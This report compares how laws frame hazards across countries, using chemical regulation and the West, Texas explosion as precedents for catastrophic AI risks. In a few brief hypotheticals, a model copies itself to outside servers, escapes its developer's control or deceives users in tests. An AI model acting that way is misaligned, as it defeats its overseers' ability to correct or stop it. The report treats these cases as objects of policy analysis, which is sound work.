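# Framings of Hazard and the Regulation of Catastrophic AI Risks across Jurisdictions

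## What is a framing of hazard, and which AI risks are at stake?

AI regulation is the body of laws and official guidance that governs how companies and public bodies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Countries differ in how strict their regulation is and which dangers it addresses. A framing of hazard is a law's underlying account of what is dangerous, who is at risk and who causes the danger. Two laws with different framings can apply to the same AI system but cover different dangers.

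Suppose a company trains a model that can write software, answer medical questions and plan laboratory work. An official at an anti-discrimination agency will want to know whether the model ranks some job applicants lower because of their ethnicity. An official in a security ministry will want to know who could steal the model, and what a hostile government or a terrorist group could do with it. An official at the medical devices regulator will ask which devices contain the model, and will take no further interest if none do. All three could do their jobs well without ever asking whether the company could switch the model off if it began to act against instructions.

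Finding out whether AI law leaves gaps of that kind requires checking the statutes, using terms with fixed meanings.

### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, however likely that harm is. A risk combines the chance that a hazard causes harm with how bad the harm would be. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), which assesses the safety of food and consumer products, illustrates the difference in *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*. A tiger can badly injure a person, so it is a hazard wherever it lives. It poses a low risk in a zoo enclosure and a much higher one in the wild because the risk depends on exposure, meaning contact with the hazard. The institute's assessors therefore identify what could harm health, describe the harm, estimate how much contact people have with the source, and then judge how likely and how serious the harm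 is. BfR acknowledges that neither word has a standard definition and that disciplines use them differently.

Technical analysts often express risk as a formula. *Cultural theory and risk* (Tansey and O'Riordan, 1999) gives it as R = PM, where P is the probability of exposure and M is the magnitude of the harm. This formula can give a possible catastrophe the same score as a routine hazard. A 1978 British government report, cited by a reviewer in The New York Review of Books in 1982, estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that a single accident at a liquefied gas plant on an island in the Thames would kill more than 1,500 people. Multiplying these numbers gives an R of at least 1.5 deaths a year, about the same as a bad road junction that kills three people every two years. Few people would treat the plant and the junction as equally serious, which is a reason to keep probability and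 severity separate in the definition instead of multiplying them.

A second difficulty, which matters more for AI, is that the P in the formula normally comes from records of past accidents. Adams (2016), in the handbook chapter *Risk and Culture*, recalls the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they do not. Adams points out that insurers have large and stable accident records for motor insurance and a few other lines, but elsewhere they need numbers that the records cannot supply. There are no such records for epidemics started with the help of an AI model, so a law on such dangers has to focus mainly on the hazard, meaning what a model can do. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, takes this approach and treats a model's capability as the hazard, because the same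 capability may or may not lead to harm.

### How societies select dangers

There are far more hazards than any government can regulate, so governments have to choose among them. The best-known account of how societies choose is *Risk and Culture* (1982), by the British anthropologist Mary Douglas and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. They start from the premise that nobody can know all the dangers they face, yet everybody must act as if they did. People therefore attend to some dangers and neglect others, and Douglas and Wildavsky argue that the size of a danger does not determine whether people attend to it. For example, they describe a people in Zaire who lived with fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites, but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning for worry and intervention.

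Their explanation is that groups focus on dangers that help hold them together. A voluntary campaign with no ranks cannot order its members to stay, and it tends to split. The threat of vast, irreversible damage from a greedy outside world gives members a reason to remain. A hierarchy instead fears foreign powers, and dissidents and crime at home, because these threaten the order it exists to keep.

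Douglas and Wildavsky wrote mostly about American environmental groups, and explaining a protest group's concerns is far from explaining a country's laws. Still, whole countries also seem to select which risks to worry about. Erik Millstone, reviewing Sheila Jasanoff's book *Designs on Nature* in *Issues in Science and Technology* (2006), describes polls from the late 1990s in which Americans largely accepted genetically modified crops but distrusted medical biotechnology, while Europeans were alarmed by the crops and fairly relaxed about the medicine. Regulatory institutions and policies differed along the same lines. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of difference that are easily confused in such comparisons. Countries may select different risks for regulation, or they may select the same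 risk and regulate it more or less strictly, as Germany, France, Britain and the Netherlands do with safety at work. Framing mainly affects selection, and even there the cultural theory is only one of eight explanations that Clahsen and colleagues review. Others include experts reading the same evidence differently and press coverage exaggerating one danger while ignoring another.

The main objection to Douglas and Wildavsky is that some dangers are real regardless of what a society attends to. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books made this objection using one of their own examples. The Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, believe that drinking milk too soon after eating vegetables contaminates the cows. This belief helps keep them apart from the farmers around them. But a herder's diet does not generally make cows ill, whereas most industrial pollutants do cause discomfort or disease,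 and the book does not emphasize this difference.

Douglas answered, according to Tansey and O'Riordan, that a society can select a danger without inventing it. Foul water was a persistent danger in fourteenth-century Europe, and it became a political matter when persecutors falsely accused Jews of poisoning the wells. The danger was real, but the society of the time supplied the blame, which drew attention to it. Adams goes further and holds that "all risk is perceived", because risk concerns the future, which exists only in the imagination.

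The distinction between hazard and risk eases this dispute. Adams's argument is reasonable for risk, since any probability of a future event is somebody's estimate, but it does not apply to hazards. The wells could make people ill before anyone had an opinion about them. It is therefore consistent to hold that hazards are real and that laws cover only some of them, and asking which AI hazards the laws have missed requires no stronger assumption.

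Douglas and Wildavsky end the book by recommending resilient institutions. They draw an analogy with an organism that has armed itself against a fixed list of dangers and copes badly with a new one. The reviewer thought the recommendation did not follow from their analysis, and wrote that one could as well conclude that a world of fast-changing technology needs more protest groups to force new dangers into view. Whichever conclusion is right, a statute that lists its hazards, like the organism, copes badly with new ones.

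### Three framings

Three framings recur in AI law. Under the rights-based framing, the danger is harm to individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the security-based framing, the danger is hostile actors, the spread of dangerous technology and threats to the state. Under the sectoral framing, the regulator of each industry or use handles the dangers that appear there. The framings differ on four questions.

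| | Rights-based | Security-based | Sectoral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm? | Individuals, such as a rejected job applicant | The state and its population | Users of a product or service, such as patients or passengers |
| Who causes it? | A company or public body, usually without meaning to | A foreign government, terrorist, spy or thief | The firm that supplies the product or service |
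| What triggers the law? | A use of AI that affects someone's rights or safety | An adversary's possible access to a dangerous technology | The arrival of AI in an activity that the law already regulates |
| Who must act? | Whoever builds or uses the system, under a rights or product safety authority | Whoever holds or exports the technology, under a security or trade ministry | The regulated firm, under its existing regulator |

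The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2024) offers a better-known division in *Digital Empires*. In Bradford's account, the United States has a market-driven model that protects free speech and innovation and limits the role of government. China has a state-driven model that pursues technological dominance and control over citizens' communications. The European Union has a rights-driven model. Bradford's categories describe whose interests tend to win when interests conflict, not what a law treats as dangerous. The rights-driven model nearly coincides with the rights-based framing, but the other models do not correspond to the other framings. The market-driven model makes an exception for national security, where the government is expected to step in, so a market-driven regime can use a security-based framing. A state-driven regime could in principle use any of the three framings.

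All of these categories are ideal types, simplified models that no real legal system matches exactly. Bradford grants that each of the three powers keeps elements of the other two models. Huq (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, is more sceptical, arguing that different rhetoric in the United States and Europe conceals a good deal of convergence. Much of Huq's evidence concerns public money, such as the roughly $39 billion in manufacturing incentives that the US chip law of 2022 authorised. This counts against the picture of a hands-off American state but has little to do with hazards. Two other events that Huq describes are more relevant, because they show the United States producing a security-based law and something close to a European one within about a month. In April 2024 Congress gave the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok 270 days to sell it or face a ban, ostensibly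 because Chinese ownership posed a security risk. A month later the state of Colorado passed an AI law that, like the European Union's AI Act, grades AI risks by the magnitude of the harm.

Other comparisons show the same mixing. *A Comparative Framework for AI Regulatory Policy* (Roberts, Ziosi and colleagues, CEIMIA, 2023) found that Britain and the United States handled AI risks domain by domain, with no overarching binding framework, and classed China as a hybrid. Xiaotong Sun's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* (University of Turku, 2026) concludes that Bradford's broad outline still held in early 2026, but accepts Wenlong Li's criticism that such typologies miss the conflicts inside each regime and the gap between legal texts and their enforcement. It is therefore safer to apply the framings to particular laws than to whole countries.

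### The catastrophic risks

A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or comparable damage. Chin's threshold is harm such as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. Some statutes define the phrase themselves, and this report uses their definitions when discussing them.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. Chin counts sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks.

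Weapons uplift is the help an AI system gives someone towards making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, beyond what they could do without it. A model that repeats what a student could find in a library gives that student no uplift, even if the text looks alarming. Chin describes the path to harm in three stages. The hazard is a model with the relevant capability, which may also make it useful for medical research. The event is the release of a weapon agent by a malicious person whom the model has helped, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

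Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to find weaknesses in other people's computer systems and break in through them. Concentration of power is the danger that AI lets a small group in a company or government gain so much control over everyone else that elections, courts and competitors can no longer check it.

Weapons uplift fits the security-based framing well because it involves a hostile person. Governments can check who the customers are, protect the model from theft and look for malicious use, all of which Chin lists as measures against intentional harm. Loss of control fits much less easily. Chin avoids the phrase "threat modelling" for AI risks in general because it implies a threat actor, and some of these risks have no clear one. When a model escapes its developer's control, there may be no hostile user, no regulated product and, until very late, no identifiable victim.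 In theory, then, loss of control is the most likely of these risks to fall outside all three framings. Lawmakers and regulators can still name it directly, and Chin notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models does so.

### Developers, deployers and training compute

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that companies can build into many products. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these. The developer trains the model and the deployer puts it to use. If a company trains a language model and a hospital uses it to summarise patients' notes, the company is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. A law that binds only deployers will govern the hospital's summaries but will not apply while the model is still in the developer's data centre.

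Laws aimed at developers need a way to distinguish frontier models from ordinary ones, and several use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates this as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data). A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would need about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A law with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would not cover that model, but would cover the same model trained on twice as much data, which would need about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

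Compute is attractive to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas testers can measure capability only once there is a model to test. But compute is only a proxy for capability. Better training methods can produce the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold may come to miss models that lawmakers would have wanted to catch. Compute is also at best a rough measure of hazard, because it doesn't indicate who will use the model or how well the developer guards it.

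### A scale of coverage

People who call catastrophic AI risks "unregulated" may mean that no law mentions the risk, that an official document mentions it but requires nothing of anyone, or that a duty exists but no official has the power to halt the activity it covers. The four-grade scale below distinguishes these cases. The scale is this reference's own, no government uses it, and the examples are invented.

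1. Not named. A country's AI law covers discrimination, privacy and unsafe products. A developer there discovers that its model has copied itself to outside servers, and no provision deals with such an event.
2. Named in advice only. A ministry publishes guidance that urges developers to test their models for weapons uplift. A developer ignores the guidance and breaks no law.
3. Binding duty on the developer. A statute requires developers of frontier models to test for weapons uplift and send the results to a ministry, which can fine them for failing to report. One developer reports an alarming result on time and releases the model the next day, lawfully.
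4. Binding duty with an authority able to stop the activity. The statute imposes the same duty, but an agency receives the results and can order the developer to suspend training or withdraw the model.

Each grade applies to one risk in one jurisdiction, so a country can have the fourth grade for weapons uplift and the first for loss of control. The grades measure only legal powers, so a country whose agency could halt a training run still gets the fourth grade even if the agency has too few staff to learn of the run.

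## What did comparisons of chemical regulation across countries find?

In the 1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that the insecticides aldrin and dieldrin caused cancer, while British authorities concluded from the same studies that they did not. Chemicals are a good test of whether framing matters because a molecule has the same properties in every country. If two governments treat it differently, the reason must be the governments themselves or how people in each country use it.

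### The same studies, opposite verdicts

Gillespie, Eva and Johnston (1979), in *Carcinogenic Risk Assessment in the United States and Great Britain*, found that the two governments disagreed for several reasons that reinforced each other. The evidence was uncertain, and the governments applied different standards for calling a substance a carcinogen, each associated with different social and scientific commitments. Other causes were which agency decided, how each country regulated pesticides, and cultural and economic considerations.

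Much of the uncertainty was about whether liver tumours in mice were evidence that aldrin and dieldrin could cause cancer in people. *Reassessment of human cancer risk of aldrin/dieldrin* (Stevenson, Walborg and colleagues, 1999) reports that the EPA relied largely on these tumours when it classified both insecticides as probable human carcinogens in 1987, and that it considered the studies of exposed people inadequate to affect the assessment. The mouse studies could not settle whether their results applied to people. An official who thinks it worse to miss a carcinogen than to ban a useful insecticide needlessly will accept the mouse studies, while one who thinks the opposite will ask for more evidence. Decades later, some toxicologists argued that dieldrin causes these tumours through a mechanism peculiar to mice, which would vindicate the British conclusion on cancer.

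Amendments to US food law in 1958 barred regulators from permitting any food additive that caused cancer in animals that ate it. Experts for Shell, which was defending the insecticides, argued that the mouse was unsuitable for cancer research. The Environmental Law Reporter (1974) warned that if Shell won, many chemicals that regulators had banned because of mouse experiments might return to the American diet.

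The choice of agency probably mattered too. In *Technological Risk and Cultures of Rationality*, Jasanoff observes that agencies that both promote and regulate a technology tend to accept more risk than agencies that only regulate. American environmentalists had successfully pressed to move pesticide regulation from the Department of Agriculture to the EPA, while in Britain the agriculture ministry kept it.

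The United States was slow to act on its verdict. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, petitioned the EPA in late 1970 to cancel the registration of both insecticides and suspend their use in the meantime. The EPA's head cancelled the registration in March 1971 but refused the suspension, and in May 1972 an appeals court told the agency to explain that refusal more fully. Cancellation only opened a proceeding, during which sales could continue. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, the proceeding was still running after more than three years and 225 million pounds of insecticide. The United States eventually banned most uses. Britain found no cancer risk and imposed no restrictions on that ground.

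Gillespie and colleagues concluded that nobody can neatly separate facts from values in decisions about regulating chemicals, but that officials still tend to justify these decisions by appealing to science.

### Different procedures, similar controls

In *Controlling Chemicals*, Brickman, Jasanoff and Ilgen (1985) widened the comparison to the United States, Britain, France and West Germany. They compared the countries' laws and procedures, and what each government did about particular substances suspected of causing cancer, including aldrin, dieldrin and the food colouring Red Dye No. 2.

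The procedures differed greatly. American regulators gave carcinogens a higher priority than the European governments did, and Jasanoff writes that no European country developed comparable programmes of testing and risk assessment. American agencies also worked more openly and documented their decisions more fully. They were sued over the quality of their technical analysis, which almost never happened elsewhere.

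The controls these procedures produced were much more alike. The book concluded that the four countries had "compiled similar records" on suspected human carcinogens (quoted in Vogel 2003, *The Politics of Risk Regulation in Europe and the United States*). The remaining differences were mostly in timing and proof. The United States was usually the first to restrict a substance significantly, and British agencies generally wanted more definite evidence before they acted. Outcomes sometimes differed too. For example, the United States banned Red Dye No. 2, while European governments only restricted its use.

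Brickman's *Science and the Politics of Toxic Chemical Regulation* (1984) explains why the procedures diverged. Officials everywhere need other people to accept their decisions, and they can seek that acceptance by relying on their rank, negotiating with the affected parties, or appealing to science. American officials could make little use of rank or negotiation, because Congress, the courts and the White House budget office could each reopen an agency's decisions. American agencies needed justifications that would survive hostile review, so they hired scientists, ran large research programmes and published long technical records with their rules.

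This opened the science to attack. Brickman writes that American institutions "place science on a pedestal and work to knock it off". A company or campaign group that lost at the agency could go to a court or a congressional committee, where its best tactic was to find the unproven assumptions in the agency's record.

European governments had parliamentary majorities, the public deferred more to civil servants, and courts seldom intervened. Officials negotiated in standing committees that included both scientists and the affected interests. France had a Higher Council on Public Hygiene for questions such as food additives, and West Germany had a committee on hazardous substances at work. In a typical French procedure, one committee member wrote a report and the full committee made a recommendation at its next session, so the process took only a few months. Members compromised because they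 knew they would keep their influence only if the committee worked, and they could leave a scientific uncertainty unresolved if everyone could accept the result. Outsiders had no good way to tell how much of that result was based on science and how much on bargaining.

Later surveys describe much the same contrast. OTA's *Researching Health Risks* (1993), a study for the US Congress, found that Britain and Germany relied on expert committees that weighed all the evidence on each chemical separately. *The role of health risk assessment and cost benefit analysis*, a survey by the research institute Resources for the Future, covered Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Canada and the European Union. It found that decision makers there were less likely than Americans to use default assumptions, which are standing rules for filling gaps in the evidence, such as a rule that whatever causes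 tumours in mice may also cause them in people.

Brickman's mechanism explains how governments justified their decisions better than it explains what they decided. If four countries with such different institutions had similar records of regulating carcinogens, the institutions alone cannot have determined the outcome. Harrison and Hoberg's *Risk, Science, and Politics* (1994), which compared the United States with Canada, supports this point. It found that Canada restricted some substances more tightly, and the United States others. It also concluded that American openness and litigation had not necessarily delayed action, so the long dieldrin proceeding may not have been typical.

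The demand for scientific proof affected which dangers American regulators noticed. They came to rely on quantitative risk assessment, which estimates how likely exposure to a substance is to cause harm such as cancer. Jasanoff argues that this method, like any framing, makes a problem manageable by leaving things out. Assessors usually study one substance at a time, so they rarely capture the combined effects of several. They play down behaviour that makes exposure worse, such as smoking among asbestos workers. Until environmental justice campaigners objected, they did not normally consider that poor neighbourhoods may be exposed to many sources at once. The method also treats danger as coming from inanimate things, although sociologists had long described disasters that people and organisations helped cause.

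### Who has to produce the data?

Testing a chemical costs money, so a law that depends on test results must also settle who provides them. The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 and the European Union's 2006 regulation on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals (REACH) did this in nearly opposite ways. *Regulating molecules "without data"* (Boullier, 2017) traces the history of both.

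The first draft of TSCA placed the burden of proof on manufacturers. The US Department of Commerce objected, and its chief lawyer obtained a compromise under which the EPA would have to prove that a chemical caused harm. To see what this meant in practice, suppose that a company has sold a solvent since 1960 and nobody has ever tested it. Under the 1976 act, the case would have gone like this:

1. The EPA added the solvent to its inventory of existing chemicals, which grew to nearly 70,000 entries, and the company went on selling it.
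2. Before it could order the company to test the solvent, the EPA had to find that the solvent might pose an unreasonable risk, or that people or the environment had substantial exposure to it. The agency often lacked the data for such a finding, which was why it wanted the tests.
3. To ban the solvent, the EPA had to show that the risk was unreasonable once it had weighed the costs of a ban, and that no less burdensome rule would be enough.

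The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos showed how hard the last step was. After ten years of research and public meetings, the agency ordered a gradual ban in 1989. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned the ban. The judges held that the agency had not properly considered milder rules and had "basically ignored the cost side of the TSCA equation". The EPA then largely gave up on banning chemicals already on the market. Boullier lists only five substances, including asbestos, that the agency had prohibited under the act in forty years.

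Throughout this period, the EPA had the legal power to stop the sale of asbestos, but the standard of proof made that power nearly useless. A comparison based only on statutory powers would still have given the United States the top rating. The act also treated new chemicals more strictly than old ones. A company had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, so a new solvent got a review that an untested one from 1960 had not.

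European law had the same weakness before REACH. A 1998 report by the European Commission found that, of 110 existing substances that the law had marked as priorities, only 19 had gone through a full risk assessment. The European inventory held more than 100,000. REACH changed what would happen to the solvent:

1. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of it a year has to register it and supply data on its properties, with more data required for larger volumes. It may not sell the solvent without registering it.
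2. If the solvent has a sufficiently dangerous property, such as damaging fertility, the authorities can list it as a substance of very high concern. They can rely on its general classification and need no new study.
3. The authorities can then move it to a second list. After a set date, nobody may use a substance on that list in the EU without an authorisation.
4. A company that wants to continue must apply for a particular use and a limited period. It has to show that it controls the risk, or that the social and economic benefits justify continued use.

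Studies had shown since the 1980s that DEHP, a plasticiser used in shower curtains, flooring and blood bags, was toxic, but this had led to little control. Sweden proposed it for listing in 2008, and since February 2015 companies have needed an authorisation to put it on the EU market. The French manufacturer Arkema applied and received a four-year authorisation for the uses it had declared.

Under REACH, authorities can act on a hazard, and the company has to argue about the risk. Under TSCA, the EPA had to prove the risk itself, so a chemical that nobody had studied could stay on the American market indefinitely.

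REACH also has gaps. Chemicals sold in quantities below one tonne don't have to be registered. Authorisation does not apply to imported goods, so a shower curtain made abroad can contain DEHP that a European factory would need permission to use. Manufacturers that export everything they make are also exempt. Authorisation might eventually cover about 1,500 of the roughly 100,000 chemicals in circulation, and most of those listed so far are old substances that industry is already replacing. Both laws deal mainly with toxicity rather than accidents, so other rules, such as the EU's Seveso directives, cover the risk of an explosion at a warehouse full of ammonium nitrate.

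Relying on companies' data creates a further problem, because regulators still have to judge it. Zwanenberg and colleagues (2025, *Environmental Sciences Europe*) found that regulatory bodies routinely accepted incomplete or flawed evidence that the products studied were unlikely to be harmful. They examined evidence of harm far more critically, sometimes rejecting it for faults they had overlooked in reassuring studies. Such leniency can make the burden of proof easy to meet even when the law places it on companies.

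Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. IRGC's *Transatlantic patterns of risk regulation* (2017) reports more testing of existing chemicals as the main effect. The EPA can now order tests without first finding a risk, must ignore costs when it judges whether a risk is unreasonable, and no longer has to choose the least burdensome rule. In March 2024, the EPA used the amended act to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the country, 35 years after its first attempt. The agency must still establish that an existing chemical poses an unreasonable risk before restricting it, so the burden of proof is lighter than it was but still falls on the EPA rather than on companies.

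REACH has changed less. Its list of substances of very high concern grew from 168 at the start of 2016 to about 250 in late 2025. The European Commission announced in 2020 that it would revise the regulation but had not published a proposal by the end of 2025.

### Did caution cross the Atlantic?

When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), it was more ambitious than any chemical regulation in Europe. The European Community's 1979 rules created procedures only for new chemicals. By 2006, Europe's rules were the more ambitious ones. Vogel argues that the same reversal happened across risk regulation, with the United States stricter from the 1960s until the mid-1980s and Europe stricter in many fields since.

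Vogel gives extensive evidence that American regulation was stricter in the earlier period. The United States banned inessential aerosols containing CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, when the European Community would agree only to a 30 per cent cut. Britain introduced nearly four times as many new medicines as the United States in the 1960s, because American approval had become so demanding. Vogel also cites a study of liquefied gas terminals, which found that California's criteria would have ruled out the site Britain chose in Scotland, while British criteria would have allowed any of the Californian sites, including Los Angeles harbour, the first one suggested.

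For the later period, Vogel's summary in The Regulatory Review lists REACH and European restrictions on beef hormones and genetically modified crops. It gives three causes for the shift. First, public alarm became more frequent in Europe. Second, American politicians divided along party lines over regulation. Third, American procedures increasingly guarded against restricting something harmless, while European officials, after several scandals, guarded against permitting something harmful.

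All of these examples were hand-picked. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tested whether the pattern held in a random sample of risks. They collected 403 lists of risks from 252 publications, mostly academic studies of how people perceive risk, and merged the entries into 2,878 distinct risks, from which they drew 100 at random. For each year from 1970 to 2004, they scored each risk +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 if the two were equal or impossible to rank. Two researchers scored every risk independently, settled their differences by discussion, and recorded how confident they were.

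Over the whole period, the average score was 0.04 weighted by confidence and −0.02 unweighted, and neither differs significantly from zero. After about 1990, scores shifted slightly towards stricter European rules. Between the first five years and the last five, the weighted score rose by 0.06 and the unweighted score by 0.12. Changes of that size would result if three to six of every hundred risks had switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones and nothing else had changed.

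| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Risks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards Europe | 21 |
| Shift towards the United States | 14 |
| Oscillating or more complex | 12 |

Only five of the 21 shifts towards Europe were complete reversals, in which the United States started out stricter and Europe ended up stricter. Vogel's argument is best known for this kind of shift.

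Hammitt and colleagues point out most of the study's limits themselves. They scored the rules as written and did not check enforcement. They counted 12 risks as ties because they could find no rules on either side. The sample gives every risk the same weight, so burglary would count as much as nuclear power. It also includes only dangers that someone had already listed, so the method can be used to compare how strictly two governments treat a recognised danger, but not to find one that both have failed to notice.

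The results still give a good reason to distrust famous cases. Beef hormones became famous because Europe and the United States disagreed about them and had a trade dispute over them. Where the two sides have similar rules, journalists have no dispute to report and scholars have little to explain, so anyone who collects well-known examples is likely to collect disagreements. *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe* (Wiener and Rogers, 2002) showed how much the choice of cases matters by comparing beef hormones, where Europe was more cautious, with mad cow disease in donated blood, where the United States was. The dieldrin case has the same bias, since Gillespie and colleagues studied it because the verdicts differed. It shows that two governments can read the same evidence in opposite ways, but not how often they do.

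Vogel restated the thesis in a 2012 book, *The Politics of Precaution*. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) compared scholars who generalise from a few cases to blind men each touching one part of an elephant. By their account, Vogel answered that his book covered only important risks to health and safety caused by business, and that a sample weighted by importance would show a larger shift. Wiener and colleagues re-examined their own sample of 100 risks and judged that business had caused at least 80 of them. The five complete reversals made up only 6 per cent of those. On importance, they replied that tobacco and fine-particle air pollution do more damage to health than almost anything else in either book, and that the United States has been the more cautious about both since 1990.

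Their case against complete reversal as a general pattern is strong. Their answer on importance is weaker, because it assumes that only 5 or 6 per cent of the risks had moved towards Europe, whereas the 2005 count had 21 moving that way and 14 moving the other. A few very large risks among the 21 could matter a great deal. Both books agree that Europe has been the more cautious on chemicals since 1990. IRGC also concluded in 2017 that there was overall parity, with differences in both directions, but it drew heavily on the same group's research, so its conclusion is not independent confirmation.

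### What carries over to AI

The closest precedent for AI in this literature is biotechnology, which is also a general technique with many uses. According to Jasanoff, American officials came to agree that genetic engineering posed no special hazard as a process, so they regulated its products. British policymakers continued to worry about the process itself because it was new and poorly understood. People in Germany saw a partly social danger, because the technique seemed to give the state power to reshape nature and human identity, and they wanted a law specifically on genetic engineering. The American approach resembles the sectoral framing, and the German one partly resembles the rights-based framing. British and German officials would have had a reason to discuss a hazard that arose from the technique rather than from a particular product, while American officials would not.

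The dispute over whether tests on mice predict harm to people has a parallel in AI. Testers may find that a model deceives its users or helps with a weapon in an experiment, and a regulator with no accident records must then decide whether that is evidence of what the model will do elsewhere. Some scholars have proposed REACH as a template for AI law because it makes companies produce the evidence of safety. If a law instead required an authority to prove danger before it could demand tests, an untested model would stay untested for lack of that proof, as untested chemicals did under TSCA.

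The chemical studies are much less useful for understanding the security-based framing, because nobody in the dieldrin dispute intended harm. The random sample included only three risks from war, security and terrorism. Europe scored as more cautious on those three, but the case studies by Wiener and colleagues found the United States more cautious about terrorism.

These comparisons also do not support ranking countries by general caution. A government that is strict about beef hormones may be lax about diesel fumes, and its record on either is weak evidence of how it will regulate an AI model that could help someone make a pathogen.

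## How did ammonium nitrate fall between American regulators?

Ammonium nitrate, a granular fertiliser, is dangerous because it can explode, whereas REACH and the Toxic Substances Control Act mainly cover poisons. It does not burn by itself, but it makes a fire hotter and may detonate if heated in a confined space or contaminated with fuel. Miners mix it with fuel oil to make a blasting explosive, and in 1995 a terrorist used a similar mixture to kill 168 people in Oklahoma City.

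American officials could treat ammonium nitrate as a danger to workers, to neighbours or to national security. In 2013 a different federal agency was responsible for each danger, and all three agencies had rules on hazardous chemicals.

### The explosion in West, Texas

On the evening of April 17, 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, a farm supplier in West, a Texas town of about 2,800 people. The company had 40 to 60 US tons (about 36 to 54 tonnes) of ammonium nitrate in plywood bins and another 100 US tons in a railcar. About 20 minutes after the first emergency call, some 30 US tons detonated.

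The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) is an independent federal body that investigates chemical accidents but cannot regulate. Its final report, *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), counts 15 dead, 12 of them emergency responders, and more than 260 injured. *Chemical Safety* (2014), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives at least 14 dead and more than 200 injured. Its figures are lower because they come from Senate testimony that the CSB's chairman gave in June 2013, before the final count.

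The blast wrecked a nursing home 500 feet away and a school at 552 feet, which was empty at that hour. When the Board reported, nobody had established how the fire started, and arson was one of three possibilities. The Board was more confident that the fire became an explosion because the building and bins were combustible, the company kept other combustible material near the fertiliser, and there were no sprinklers.

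### Two lists of dangerous chemicals

In 1990, after a series of major chemical accidents in the United States and abroad, Congress told two agencies to write rules to prevent more. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, issued its process-safety rule in 1992. EPA, which protects the surrounding community, issued its Risk Management Program rule in 1996. Each rule applies only to companies that hold more than a set quantity of a chemical on its list. Those companies must work out what could go wrong and take steps to prevent it.

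EPA's list included the company's other dangerous fertiliser, anhydrous ammonia, a gas that can kill people who inhale it. The company therefore had to file an accident plan for its ammonia tanks. Its 2011 plan named toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes as hazards, but not fire or explosion. When EPA inspected the site in 2006, it checked the ammonia but not the ammonium nitrate.

The list also seems to have affected what people at the scene feared. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, reports that the volunteer firefighters were wary only of the ammonia tanks as they approached the burning building. CSB found that employees and responders knew more about the dangers of ammonia than about those of ammonium nitrate, and attributed the difference to EPA's rule. The explosion damaged the ammonia tanks but did not burst them.

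EPA officials told GAO that they left ammonium nitrate off the agency's list because it was neither toxic nor flammable. The first list, in 1994, also had a category for high explosives, but that category followed a transport classification that does not count the fertiliser as an explosive. Explosives makers challenged the category, arguing that other agencies already controlled their products well enough, and EPA dropped it in 1998 as part of a settlement. EPA had also considered listing unstable and reactive chemicals, including pure ammonium nitrate, but put off the decision because it lacked an adequate technical basis for estimating how an accident would affect the neighbours.

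OSHA appears to have left ammonium nitrate off its list by mistake. The agency had decided to list every chemical with a reactivity rating of 3 or 4, the two highest, and ammonium nitrate is rated 3. OSHA officials could find no document explaining its absence, and CSB concluded that the omission was inadvertent. In the late 1990s, OSHA staff drafted a proposal to add it, but the effort failed for lack of resources.

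Adding it would still not have brought the company under the process-safety rule. OSHA exempted retailers, and included any business that earned more than half its income from sales to end users, in this case farmers. The company was also exempt from the rule for its ammonia, although it held more than three times the threshold quantity.

### A storage rule that few people knew about

OSHA did have one rule that applied. Since 1971 it had required anyone storing 1,000 pounds or more of ammonium nitrate, including fertiliser, to store it safely. The rule was lenient, however. It allowed wooden buildings, and wooden bins if the owner treated them to keep the chemical from soaking in. It required sprinklers only for more than 2,500 tons of bagged material.

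The company broke even this rule, because its bins were untreated. OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985, when it fined the company $30 over ammonia. In 2012, about 2,200 OSHA and state inspectors reached roughly 1 per cent of employers. The Board found no citations nationwide under the ammonium nitrate provisions between 1999 and the explosion.

Many fertiliser dealers did not know the rule applied to them. It is in the middle of a standard called "Explosives and Blasting Agents", and in 1997 the industry's main trade association, The Fertilizer Institute, told EPA that the rule did not cover sites without explosives. CSB says this interpretation was wrong, but that OSHA needed to explain the rule better. There is some evidence that an inspection would have helped, since the owners had promptly corrected other violations when inspectors pointed them out.

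### Fertiliser as something to steal

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) regulated the same chemical for a different reason. Under its Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which began in 2007, the process had four steps:

1. A site holding more than a threshold quantity of any of 322 chemicals reported it to the department.
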